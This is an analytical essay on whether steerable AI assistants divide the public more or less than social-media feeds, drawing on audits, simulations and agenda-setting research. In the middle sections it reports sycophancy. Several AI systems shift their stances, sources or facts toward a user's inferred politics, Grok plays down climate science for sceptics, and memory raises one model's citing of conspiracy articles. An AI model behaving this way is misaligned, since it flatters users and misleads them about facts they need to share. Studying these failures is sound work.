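A trial on a few people compares those with *d* = 1 to those with *d* = 0 while *s* stays close to zero, so it can estimate only *b*. If the algorithm changes for everyone, the effect is *b* + *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 0.40, *b* is −0.02 and *c* is −0.30. The trial would show that losing local news lowers the chance of attending the meeting by only two percentage points, because friends still mention it. But if everyone lost local news, the chance would fall from 40% to 8%.

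*c* could also be positive. If every feed dropped local news, people might go back to buying a local newspaper, and the total effect would then be smaller than the trial suggested. To find out, researchers would need to change the feeds of whole towns and compare them with other towns. Until someone does this, the small effects in individual trials are not good evidence that changing everyone's feed would be harmless, nor are they evidence that it would be harmful.

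Feeds also affect what people write. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, writers may produce more of them, and then the control group in any trial will see angrier posts too. In his newsletter, Never Met a Science, the political scientist Kevin Munger argues that even experiments as large as the Meta ones couldn't vary the platform's history or its effects on the people who create content. He objects to headlines that treated the results as clearing Facebook.

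Researchers can change everyone's feed at once in a simulation, but the users aren't real people. In Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026), *Segregation Before Polarization*, 500 simulated users hold opinions from −1 to 1 and each start out following about 15 others. A user ignores any post more than 0.45 away from their own opinion and moves some way towards the average of the rest. For example, a user at 0.2 who sees posts at 0.5, 0.1 and −0.6 ignores the last one. The other two average 0.3, so moving halfway would put the user at 0.25. Users also sometimes unfollow someone they disagree with and follow someone whose recommended post they agree with.

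When the simulated platform recommended posts close to each user's opinion, the network tended to split into like-minded clusters first, and opinions polarised only later. The eventual split was also more intense than when the platform recommended accounts that shared many contacts with the user. If real networks behave this way, an early survey could find no rise in polarisation even though people in different clusters had already stopped hearing from each other. The model gives each user only one opinion and one feed, so it shows that this order of events is possible, but not that it is happening.

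### From feeds to assistants

Some of the research on feeds applies fairly directly to assistants. It shows that researchers need to separate the effects of software from those of users' choices, and that a large change in what people see may change what they think only slightly. It also suggests that early exposure can last, since a person who follows an activist account keeps seeing its posts. An assistant's stored memory might have a similar effect if a passing interest in one campaign continues to shape later answers.

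Friends did much to narrow the news that liberals saw on Facebook, but assistants have no direct equivalent. An assistant can usually draw on the open web and on a model that millions of other people also use. Audits that compare answers across user profiles could test whether assistants give people different facts.

An assistant also mainly answers questions, while a feed brings up subjects nobody asked about. Someone who opens Facebook to look at a cousin's wedding photos may see a post about the river, but someone who asks an assistant for a cake recipe probably won't read about it. Assistants may therefore do more than feeds to reduce the chance encounters that Sunstein valued. But when someone does ask a political question, the answer may affect them more than a post would. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that their experiment found no effect partly because politics is a small part of what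 people see on Facebook. That explanation doesn't apply to someone who asks an assistant how to vote on a ballot measure and reads nothing else about it.

A feed selects posts that other people have written, and everyone who sees a post sees the same words. Two neighbours can argue about it or send it to a third. An assistant may summarise the same article differently for each of them, leaving out the costs for one and the health risks for the other. Unless they open the original, neither can easily tell what the other has read. Assistants are also harder to study, because researchers can count how many people saw a post but can't as easily count how many received the same point in different words.

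Posts also come with likes, comments and shares, which give users a rough idea of what other people have noticed. A conversation with an assistant is private and normally has none of these, so it is a poor basis for coordination even when many people receive the same answer. But feeds can give a badly distorted picture of other people. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) collected tweets from the feeds of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The tweets selected by the platform's algorithm were more hostile to the other political party than the newest tweets from accounts the users followed, and users said the selected tweets made them feel worse about that party. An assistant that gives users no impression of other people might therefore do less harm than a feed that makes other people seem like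 enemies.

Feeds and assistants also have different commercial incentives, though the difference is perhaps smaller than it first appears. Feeds make money from advertising, and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014), in *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, describes how companies track what people read, watch and search for to target them with individual advertisements. Platforms therefore have a reason to keep people scrolling. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of reaction, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes. A company that sells subscriptions to an assistant has less reason to waste its users' time, but it still needs them to renew, and people tend to prefer a chatbot that takes their side.

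Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's algorithm with a feed that ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This is the closest parallel to steering an assistant. Users didn't prefer the political tweets that Twitter's algorithm picked for them. The feed based on their stated preferences contained less anger and less hostility towards the other party, but it may also have contained more tweets that agreed with their existing views. If steering an assistant has the same effect, people could become calmer about their opponents while hearing less of what those opponents think.

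## Whether assistants tell different users different things

Steerable assistants can divide the public only if they give different users different content and people rely on it, which are the first two premises of the argument. Content can diverge in four ways. Two residents who ask about the polluted river might get different facts, such as whether the plant's discharge is above the legal limit. They might get the same facts from different sources, one from the local newspaper and the other from the company's website. The assistant might take different stances, blaming the company in one answer and the regulator in the other. Or it might answer one resident and decline to answer the other.

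Some of these differences matter more than others to people who need to act together. Neighbours with different opinions can still have a useful argument if they have the same facts, but if their facts differ, they may not realise what they disagree about. A refusal is perhaps the hardest difference to notice because, as Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, someone who gets no answer can't know that another user got one.

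### Why training on human ratings produces sycophancy

An assistant can drift towards its user's opinions without anyone asking it to, because of how developers train it. They first train a model to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. They then show it questions paired with good answers, so that it learns to answer a question instead of following it with another one. In the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes several answers to each prompt, typically between four and nine, and people rank them from best to worst. The developers use these rankings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and adjust the assistant until its answers score highly.

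The people who rank answers tend to prefer those that agree with the opinion in the prompt. The reward model therefore learns to give credit for agreement as well as for quality. In simplified form, the score of an answer *y* is

$$r(y) = q(y) + \lambda\,a(y)$$

where *q* is the answer's quality, *a* is 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, and *λ* is the credit that raters give for agreement. Suppose, as an invented example, that an accurate answer contradicting the user has a quality of 0.8, a weaker answer agreeing with the user has a quality of 0.7, and *λ* is 0.2. The weaker answer wins by 0.9 to 0.8. Timoneda connects this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Past a certain point, training an assistant to please the raters makes its answers worse by the standard the ratings were supposed to capture.

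Assistants can tell different users different things even when the developer pools everyone's ratings, so a conservative and a liberal may get different answers from an assistant that has no memory and no settings.

Developers also write rules for political questions. OpenAI's published rules tell its models not to have an agenda, and Anthropic scores its models on even-handedness. According to Timoneda, neither company's document states how an assistant should treat a user whose politics it has inferred.

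### Six systems and one question about abortion

Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six AI systems in the summer of 2026. Three were commercial models (OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and xAI's Grok 4.3). The others were open-weight models, which anyone can download, from Google (Gemma), Mistral and DeepSeek. Scripted users sent the same kinds of message in the same order and differed only in a randomly assigned political identity.

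In the abortion conversations, most users revealed their views over seven messages of small talk. They then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Other conversations opened with the question, to measure each system's default. Two language models judged whether each answer took a position and, if so, scored it from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). An answer that described both sides without choosing one counted as a refusal.

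The third column of the table shows the lowest and highest averages among the groups of users, counting only answers that took a position. The shift is how far those answers moved with each step on a five-step scale from strongly conservative to strongly liberal.

| System | Refusals | Average stance by group | Shift per step | Answers behind the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 | 0.79 | 649 |
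| Claude | 92% | mostly moderate | 0.30 | 65 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 | 0.73 | 122 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 | 1.53 | 178 |
| Mistral | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 | 0.43 | 135 |
| Gemma | 100% | none | none | 0 |

GPT nearly always took a position, but which position depended on the user. It told strong liberals that abortion should be legal in almost all cases, while its answers to strong conservatives averaged near the middle. Claude varied mainly in whether it took a position, which it did in 35% of its answers to strong conservatives but only about 3% of its answers to everyone else. Gemma summarized both sides for everyone without taking a position. This may frustrate users, but it gives them all much the same information and comes close to what Sorensen and colleagues call Overton pluralism.

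The evidence is strongest for GPT, because the other systems so rarely took a position. Timoneda also counted every refusal as whatever stance would most weaken the result. On abortion, only GPT's shift held up under this harsh test. The judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were also among the systems being studied, but the main results held with either judge alone. Their classifications also agreed reasonably well with a human coder's on a sample of 700.

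Systems that refused direct questions had sometimes already expressed a view. In an exploratory analysis, the judges scored the replies that users got while they were still explaining their own opinions. By the last of these, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 to strong conservatives and 6.91 to strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26. Both systems then declined most of the direct questions, so a check that looks only at answers to those questions would miss the difference.

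Averages can also hide divergence. A system that gives liberals a 9 and conservatives a 1 has the same average as one that gives everyone a 5. Timoneda compared Grok 4.3 with conversations he had saved from Grok 3 a few months earlier. If refusals count as 5, the average fell only from 5.10 to 4.72. But among answers that took a position, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 for strong liberals, while Grok 4.3 averaged between 3.9 and 4.7 for liberals. Grok 4.3 still adapted to conservatives. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI intended the change, but it shows that a new release can alter what one political group hears without moving the average much, and users may never notice.

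### Where assistants held firm

On questions with a settled answer, most of the divergence disappeared. All six systems gave users who sympathised with the Nazi period the same condemnation of it as they gave neutral users. On climate change, the answers that GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral gave to strong sceptics and to firm believers in the science differed by less than 0.2 on a ten-point scale, and nearly all the answers were at the top of the scale. Timoneda found the same pattern for vaccine safety.

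Grok was the clear exception. It scored 9.64 for agreement with the scientific consensus on climate when it knew nothing about the user, but its answers to strong sceptics averaged 6.78. In most of those answers, Grok said that people cause climate change but played down how serious it is. In roughly a quarter, it described the warming as mostly natural and the threat as exaggerated.

Timoneda counts the other five systems as keeping the same position with all users, but Gemma did so only when it took a position at all. It took one in 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96% for everyone else. Sceptics probably learned nothing false from this, but they were the people who most needed to hear the evidence and the least likely to get a clear statement of it.

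On a control question about pineapple on pizza, all six systems moved towards the user's taste, including those most reserved about abortion. They can evidently adapt to a user's opinions but do so less on political subjects. Timoneda calls this restraint a choice by the developers. That may be too strong, since he also accepts that some behaviour emerges from training without anyone planning it. Restraint on one topic doesn't guarantee restraint on another. DeepSeek mostly declined to take a position on abortion but readily took the user's side on Catalan independence.

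### What one remembered sentence does to the sources

Timoneda's users revealed their politics during the conversation, but an assistant with memory may already have a record of a user's politics when the conversation begins. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) tested the effect of a single stored memory. He built TRACE, an open research set-up that lets a model search and open web pages while the researcher controls what it finds. Three OpenAI models and three Claude models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, answered five questions about the 2026 American midterm elections, such as which party would win the Senate.

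For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles in every trial, and only the memory changed. Three articles came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist ones and three from right-leaning ones, and the tenth contained a false claim or a conspiracy theory. Some of the 3,000 trials had no memory, and others included a short note that, for example, the user was a Republican or liked to read a particular publication.

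A stated preference for a publisher had the largest effect. It raised the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three sources by 33 percentage points for left-leaning and centrist publishers and by 39 points for right-leaning ones. Many users would consider this good service, since they had said what they liked to read. But the effect on what readers have in common depends on how many sources an assistant cites. The Claude models cited about seven of the ten articles, so a preference mainly changed the order of the sources. The OpenAI models cited about three, so promoting one source usually meant leaving out another. With GPT-6 Astra, a preference for a right-leaning publisher raised the share of answers in which it appeared near the top from 24% to 78%.

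Hagar measured political balance by taking the first *n* articles cited, up to three, and comparing the number from right-leaning publishers, *R*, with the number from left-leaning ones, *L*:

$$B = \frac{R - L}{n}$$

An answer with two left-leaning articles and one right-leaning one has a balance of −0.33, and swapping one of the left-leaning articles for a right-leaning one changes it to +0.33. A memory that the user was a Republican moved the average 0.125 to the right, as much as making that swap in about one answer in five. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved it only 0.035 to the left, which could have been chance. Hagar suggests the models had less room to move left because they already leaned that way. But their starting averages ran from −0.10 to −0.36 on a scale that goes down to −1, so lack of room is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

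The models did not appear to infer users' politics from their occupations. Being a college professor or a real estate broker made no significant difference, although the first is among the most Democratic jobs in America and the second is among the most Republican.

Another memory recorded that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election. It moved the sources to the right by about as much as the Republican memory did. It also raised the share of answers citing the article with the false claim or conspiracy theory by 6.3 percentage points on average, but the models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 cited such articles in 24% of its answers without the memory and 54% with it, and was the only model with a statistically clear rise. The three OpenAI models never cited them. Citing such an article puts it in front of a reader who is already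 inclined to believe it, although a citation isn't an endorsement and an article about election fraud is arguably relevant to this user.

The experiment didn't test ChatGPT or Claude as their customers use them, and the effect in a real product could be smaller or larger. A commercial assistant's memory builds up over many conversations, and one sentence about politics might have less influence among hundreds about cooking and work. But Hagar held the search results constant, while ChatGPT's memory can also change the wording of a search, which could increase the effect.

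Hagar notes that audits of traditional search engines found relatively little personalisation. Eli Pariser's story of two friends who got different results for "BP" may therefore have been unusual for the search engines of its day, though it seems to fit an assistant with memory better.

### Differences in wording and priorities

The way people phrase a question can reveal their politics, even without memory or small talk. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. On a five-point scale, the answers moved an average of 0.74 points towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Changing the words reversed which side the model supported in 16.9%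 of pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three closed models, so this problem may be smaller in the products most people use.

Political assumptions in the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. For example, one version of an immigration question might mention pressure on public services, and another might mention migrants' contribution to economic growth. Part of this effect may be the model engaging with the point the user raised, as a helpful person would. An assistant that responds to wording can therefore treat users differently even if they have switched off its memory and told it nothing about themselves. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also gave the models short descriptions of users. Describing someone as liberal or conservative consistently changed the answers, while race, gender, age and education made little difference.

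These studies mostly measured the stance of an answer, but people planning to act together also need to know which problems others think are urgent. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, a small test of ChatGPT itself, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) found differences in which problems it treated as urgent. They created accounts for a user with typical Republican opinions on four issues and a user with typical Democratic opinions on them. They gave ChatGPT these opinions through custom instructions in some tests and stored memories in others, without naming a party.

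ChatGPT gave the Republican and Democratic users different ideas about what to do next but similar information about events. When asked for three ways to improve America, it suggested local school choice, border security and more accountable government to the Republican user with custom instructions. Its suggestions to the Democratic user included more equal school funding, electoral reform and clean energy. When the two users asked for three recent news stories, its selection showed no relation to their politics, and it gave them similar accounts of how climate change affects the world.

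This was a qualitative study of an older model, GPT-4o, with only a few answers to each question. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured how many words the answers shared. The answers the Republican user got with memories shared about as few words with those the same user got with custom instructions as with those the Democrat got with memories. Shared words are therefore a poor guide to whether two people have received the same message.

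ChatGPT stored the Democratic user's support for diversity programmes in its memory after one message. It argued with the Republican user and still hadn't stored that user's opposition to the programmes after 20 messages, doing so only when the researchers explicitly told it to remember. The Democratic user's memory already contained one opinion, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that some people may find an assistant easier to steer than others do.

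Researchers still have not agreed on how to decide when two answers differ enough to matter. An audit of 12 models during the 2024 election used a mathematical measure of text similarity and found that answers could change substantially when the user mentioned a party or a demographic group. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* that this measure may pick up differences in style as well as substance. To develop a cheaper method of measurement, they collected 14,400 human judgements of whether pairs of answers from the audit meant the same thing. They conclude that where to draw the line is partly a question of values. For example, the omission of one candidate's tax plan might not matter to one voter but could decide another's vote.

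### How many people ask

OpenAI reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users of ChatGPT, and Google reports more than a billion monthly users of Gemini, according to *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026). Kotran also cites 2026 surveys by the Pew Research Center, in which half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily. The most common use was searching for information, which 42% of adults had done.

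"Information" is a broad category, though. Kotran's example is his father checking whether his medicines interact, and someone who asks an assistant about this every day may still get all their news from television. A much smaller share of people use chatbots for election information. In a September 2026 survey by the software company Qlik, which Hagar cites, 11% of registered voters said they did. Even if an assistant told each of those voters something different, the other 89% would still learn about the candidates from other sources.

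The second premise is therefore only partly true of elections so far. But assistants may have quite a strong influence on the people who do ask them about elections. Timoneda cites experiments in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and others in which such conversations changed people's preferences between candidates. Reliance on assistants could also matter outside ordinary politics. For example, when a resident asks which water filter to buy, the answer may affect whether they ever hear about a campaign to clean the river.

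### The argument that assistants bring opinion together

Several writers argued in early 2026 that assistants will make the public less divided. The philosopher Dan Williams argues that social media moved influence away from experts and towards ordinary people's beliefs and biases, and that language models return it to experts. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force". Williams builds on an argument by the journalist Dylan Matthews, who expects language models to reverse the effect of social media and bring "people's senses of reality closer together", as quoted by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site.

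In a passage quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times argues that the printing press and TikTok both amplified radical and anti-establishment voices by letting many more people publish. Elites and experts dominated radio and television because these were expensive to run, and he expects the effect of chatbots to be more like that of broadcasting. His article uses data from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans, and Kotran says he first became interested in the subject because of a simulation that Burn-Murdoch published. The results of any such simulation depend heavily on whether the simulated users reveal their politics, because the audits found that models often answer differently when users do.

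Kotran adds a commercial reason to expect convergence. AI companies build their models mainly for businesses, and lawyers and bankers need accurate answers. But the companies also sell to consumers, who tend to prefer agreement, so the two markets may create conflicting incentives for how a model should answer.

Another reason to expect convergence is that different companies' models resemble each other. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six leading models on 1,540 questions from American opinion surveys. Without information about who was asking, each model answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 57–63% of the questions, and on 75–82% of the most partisan ones. All six models in Hagar's experiment also favoured left-leaning sources when they had no memory of the user. If people with different politics all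 got these default answers, they would hear much the same thing.

But the models' answers shifted when the prompt stated the user's politics. Törnberg and Schimmel took 500 of the more partisan survey questions and added a sentence identifying the user as a conservative Republican. The share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. Identifying the user as a progressive Democrat raised it to 85–93%. By the study's main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

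Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume a left-leaning questioner by default. When asked who was likely to be putting such questions, the models nearly always named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked what answer that person wanted, 75% of the time they picked the one Democrats prefer. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's report about its own assumptions isn't reliable evidence of how it works. The multiple-choice format also exaggerates the effect compared with ordinary use, because it gives a model little opportunity to set out both sides. The systems Timoneda tested could set out both sides, and most of them usually did on abortion. In his audit, GPT also moved almost as far from its default for strong liberals as for strong conservatives, so the imbalance may not carry over to real conversations.

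The audits also found large differences between companies' models. Gemma will not give a verdict on abortion, while GPT almost certainly will. If people choose an assistant partly for its politics, as many do with newspapers, that choice could divide them even if no assistant personalised its answers.

### When answers that differ can still narrow a disagreement

An assistant can adapt to its users and still bring them closer together. Suppose that a strong conservative starts at 0 on the abortion scale and a strong liberal at 10, and that each moves part of the way towards the answer they receive. If *G* is the gap between them at the start, *D* the gap between the two answers, and *w* the share of the distance that each person moves, the new gap is

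$$G' = G - w\,(G - D)$$

This example sets *w* to 0.2, purely for illustration. If both users get the same answer, *D* is 0 and the gap shrinks from 10 to 8. GPT's averages for the two groups were 3.58 apart, which would shrink the gap to about 8.7. DeepSeek's were 8.12 apart when it took a position, which would shrink the gap to about 9.6. In this example, GPT's adapted answers produce nearly two-thirds as much convergence as a single answer for everyone.

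This gives the convergence argument a fair amount of support, because people who don't get a partly sympathetic answer from an assistant may instead read a feed full of people who agree with them. But the calculation assumes that people move towards the views they hear. If an agreeable answer instead makes them more certain of their own views, as in the experiments on sycophancy, the gap between users' views could grow even though every answer is more moderate than the person who asked for it.

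How much the answers differ also depends on the question. The convergence argument is strongest where the evidence is strong, such as on whether people are warming the climate. On that question, most of the assistants Timoneda tested gave sceptics nearly the same answer as everyone else, even under pressure. The argument is weaker on contested policy, where the small ChatGPT study suggests that the assistant can give users different priorities even when it describes the facts the same way. Two users who agree on the effects of climate change might still get different lists of what the country should do first.

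None of these audits tested the strongest kind of steering, in which a user tells the assistant to argue from their political position, trust certain sources and leave out objections. The users mostly revealed only who they were or what they liked. The pizza question suggests that the systems could adapt much further than they did on politics, so convergence partly depends on developers continuing to limit how far they adapt. A developer that wants to please a particular audience can loosen those limits, and someone who dislikes one company's limits can switch to another company's model or download an open one.

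The convergence argument also leaves out Williams's own claim, reported in another summary by Hvylya, that social media helped populists partly by making it easier to mobilise around views outside the elite. Some of those views were conspiracy theories, and fewer people may act on them if assistants steer opinion towards experts. But if private conversations replace feeds, people with a true complaint could also lose an easy way to organise.

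Local problems such as the polluted river probably fit neither the settled nor the contested category. Experts have no established view on one town's water, and the model may have learned nothing about it in training. The only evidence may be a local newspaper report and the company's reply. An assistant that cites seven sources would probably mention both, but one that cites three might leave out the newspaper for a resident whose profile lists other publications.

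## A shared agenda

Before the residents of the river town can act together, enough of them have to care about the river at the same time. A shared agenda is the small set of issues that many people consider important at once. They don't have to agree about those issues. A worker at the plant and an angler may both put the river first, though the worker wants to save the plant and the angler wants to close it. They will read the same reports, go to the same meeting and press the same officials for a decision. A hundred residents who all favour clean water but are each busy with something else will probably do less about it, even though they agree more. This common list of problems is part of what Sunstein feared losing when he wrote about shared experiences.

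### How news coverage sets an agenda

In 1963 the political scientist Bernard Cohen wrote that the press often fails to tell people what to think but is very good at telling them what to think about. McCombs and Shaw (1972), in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, tested this idea with data from the 1968 American presidential campaign. They interviewed 100 registered voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, who hadn't firmly decided how to vote. Each voter named the main things they thought the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They then compared these answers with political coverage in nine newspapers, magazines and television broadcasts, which supplied nearly all of the town's political news.

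The issues that got the most coverage were also the ones voters named most. The correlation was 0.967 for major news items and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 is a perfect match. McCombs and Shaw also looked at the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. In 18 of 24 comparisons, these voters' priorities matched the news as a whole better than they matched news about their own side. This suggests that they had not mainly followed news about their own side, and that people who preferred different candidates had taken in much the same list of problems.

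McCombs and Shaw didn't claim to prove that the media caused this. The Vietnam War, for example, could have worried voters and filled the newspapers without either influencing the other. The paper's breakdown of coverage also lists only five main issues, and a very high correlation is easier to get by chance with so few. In a later overview, McCombs reports that most comparisons of this kind give a correlation of at least 0.5, which is substantial but much less striking.

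*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News* (1982) describes how researchers argued for years about whether news coverage shapes public concerns or follows them. In its experiments, people watched newscasts edited to include more about a chosen problem, and they generally came to rate that problem as more important. But researchers chose what these people watched, so the experiments differed from ordinary viewing.

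King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, ran an experiment on real news. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American outlets to help, and 33 of them took part in the main experiment. In each of 35 rounds, two to five outlets agreed to write about the same subject within a broad policy area, such as immigration or water. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks that they expected to have similar news and randomly chose one of them for publishing the articles. They counted Twitter posts about the whole policy area in both weeks.

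On the first day, the articles raised the number of posts by 19.4%. The effect faded to nothing by about the sixth day. Over the week, the articles produced 13,166 extra posts, equal to 62.7% of an ordinary day's posts on the subject, or about 10% of an ordinary week's. The number of people posting also rose, so the increase didn't come only from the same people posting more often. The effect was about the same for Democrats and Republicans, for men and women, and in every region. King and colleagues conclude that the country was having one conversation, at least among people who use social media.

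The design also avoids a problem with the feed experiments, which changed the feeds of a few people and left everyone else's the same. King and colleagues randomised weeks for the whole country, so their estimate includes the effect of people hearing about an article from somebody else. The estimate doesn't show what people privately considered important, since a person can post about water without ranking it highly. The experiment also ended in March 2016, before people could ask ChatGPT for the news.

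Newer experiments support the other half of Cohen's remark. Anand, King and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets*, worked with Focus Online, a large German news site, on four topics including crime and the economy. Whether the site's editors published true or false news strongly affected what readers knew, but barely affected their political attitudes or the policies they wanted. The study didn't measure which issues readers thought mattered most, but a public can evidently learn the same facts from the same outlet and still disagree about what to do.

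### Whether the public's agenda has fragmented

In 1972 about 28% of Americans named defence as the country's most important problem. In 2019 the most common answer was the workings of government, at only 15.6%. These figures come from *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* (2023), which also tracks a fuller measure of how widely people's answers spread. If *p* is the share of people who name each issue and *n* is the number of issues, then

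$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \ln p_i$$

The result is 0 if everyone names the same problem and 1 if people divide evenly among all of them. With four issues, a public that splits 85, 5, 5 and 5 scores about 0.42. In the United States this measure has generally risen since the mid to late 1980s. Earlier researchers linked the rise to education, partisanship and the growing number of news sources. Coverage in long-established outlets hadn't become more varied, which suggests that people were making different choices from a larger set of sources.

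The 2023 study tested the effect of choice on 433 Americans. One group picked a story from ten headlines with short summaries, another saw the headline and summary of a single story about immigration, and a control group saw nothing. Everyone then rated the importance of 15 issues. People who chose their story rated 10.45 issues as important on average, compared with 9.66 for those shown the immigration story and 10.27 for the control group. Only the difference between the first two groups was statistically significant.

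This is weaker support for fragmentation than it appears, because the experiment measured how many issues each person cared about, not whether different people cared about the same ones. If every participant had rated all 15 issues as important, measured diversity would have been at its maximum even though everyone's list was identical.

Other findings suggest that people can follow more issues without losing the common ones. A study of Catalonia, described in conference notes on snurb.info, compared people's priorities with the online news they were observed reading. Those with a richer online news diet had longer and more varied agendas, but they also had more in common. According to the GDELT Project's *Public "agendamelding" In The United States*, a study of survey data and online news from 2015 to 2020 found that Americans of different ideologies had similar agendas. However, that study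 covered only the five most popular issues, so it couldn't show what had happened to less popular ones.

Galston (2015) found both patterns in a Pew survey. Democrats cared much more than Republicans about global warming and the poor, and Republicans cared more about the military and moral decline. But majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents shared a set of top priorities. Cavari and Freedman (2019) point out in *From Public to Publics* that national totals can conceal differences between the parties. If half the country names inflation and half names climate change, *H* is the same whether people are split by party or within every household.

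It's also unclear how much harm a wider agenda does. In *Beyond polarization and priming*, Meirick and Edy (2022) used data from 1975 to 2014 and found that Americans trusted their government less when the public agenda was more diverse. Perhaps a government that receives conflicting demands disappoints more people. But people who distrust their government may also find more things wrong with the country.

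### A hundred issues and five places

Overlap in the issues people follow matters even if nobody pays less attention. Suppose there are 100 issues, each person follows five, and officials respond only to issues that more than 20% of people follow. If everyone follows the same five, officials respond to all five. If people spread their attention evenly over all 100, each issue has a following of 5% and officials respond to none. If everyone follows one shared issue and people spread their other four choices evenly over the remaining 99, officials respond only to the shared issue, because the others have followings of about 4% each.

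People make the same effort in all three cases, but officials respond to five issues in the first, none in the second and one in the third. The public in the second case might be very well informed, since each person could know more about their five issues than anyone did when they all read the same front page.

A public can get more problems dealt with by spreading its priorities somewhat than by overlapping completely, but if it spreads them too far, it gets none dealt with. If people spread their five places evenly over *m* issues, each issue has a following of 5/*m*. With 24 issues, that is 20.8%, so all 24 qualify, but with 25 it is exactly 20%, and none does. Real officials don't stop responding so abruptly, and they can't work on 24 problems as easily as on five. They also respond to much smaller groups, such as farmers, who may vote on a single issue and remember how their representative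 voted.

### When the user sets the topic

In the 1960s, a businessperson who watched the evening news for stock prices also had to sit through the report on Vietnam. *The effect of selective exposure on agenda diversity* uses this example to explain how broadcasting gave people common concerns they hadn't sought out. With an assistant, the user's question sets the topic, so someone who asks about stock prices gets only stock prices. Even an assistant that answers each question the same way for everyone will leave people with different agendas if they ask about different things.

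People often ask their assistants about the same things because events prompt questions. If the river turned orange overnight, hundreds of residents would ask why the next morning. An assistant is less likely to help with a slow problem that has no visible sign, since people have to know about it before they can ask.

Some assistants now also choose topics themselves. In *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), OpenAI describes a feature that does research overnight and presents the results the next day as short cards. It chooses subjects using ChatGPT's memory of the user, past chats and feedback, and can also use Gmail and Google Calendar if the user connects them. OpenAI's examples include follow-ups on subjects the user often discusses, dinner ideas, and next steps in triathlon training. Users can rate the cards and ask for particular things, such as tennis news or a Friday round-up of local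 events. Pulse launched in September 2025 as a preview for Pro subscribers, so few people had it.

Pulse picks a separate front page for each user, rather than one for all readers as a newspaper editor does. In the river town, the angler and the swimmer could then get their separate advice without asking, and might hear less about their neighbours' concerns.

But a briefing could also restore some of the chance encounters that a question-and-answer assistant lacks, for instance by including a card about the river. In the small study by Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, ChatGPT's choice of recent news stories showed no relation to the user's politics, so a user who asked Pulse for the day's main news might get much the same list as everyone else. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how much two users' briefings have in common, so it's hard to know which effect is larger.

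### Voting on a dispute that people see differently

Even people who all consider the river the most important issue may understand the dispute differently, and this can leave a vote without a stable result. Suppose three council members must choose between closing the plant, making the town pay for a treatment works, and doing nothing. They rank the options as follows.

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
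|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Close | Treat | Nothing |
| Ben | Treat | Nothing | Close |
| Cara | Nothing | Close | Treat |

Ana and Cara prefer closing the plant to treating the water. Ana and Ben prefer treating the water to doing nothing. Ben and Cara prefer doing nothing to closing the plant. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so this is a Condorcet cycle, and whoever sets the order of voting can decide the outcome. If the council first votes between closing and treating, closing wins and then loses to doing nothing. A chair who wanted to treat the water would hold that option back until the last vote.

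Ana and Ben see the dispute as a question of how strictly to deal with pollution, with doing nothing at one end, treatment in the middle and closure at the other. Cara is thinking about the town's budget, and she ranks the treatment works last because it costs the most. If she came to see the dispute as the others do, she could still prefer doing nothing, but her second choice would be treatment. Treatment would then beat closure with the votes of Ben and Cara, and beat doing nothing with the votes of Ana and Ben. The cycle would disappear without anyone changing their first choice.

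Preferences of this kind are single-peaked, which means that all the options fit on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite on either side. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences on the same line can't produce a cycle, even if their favourites differ.

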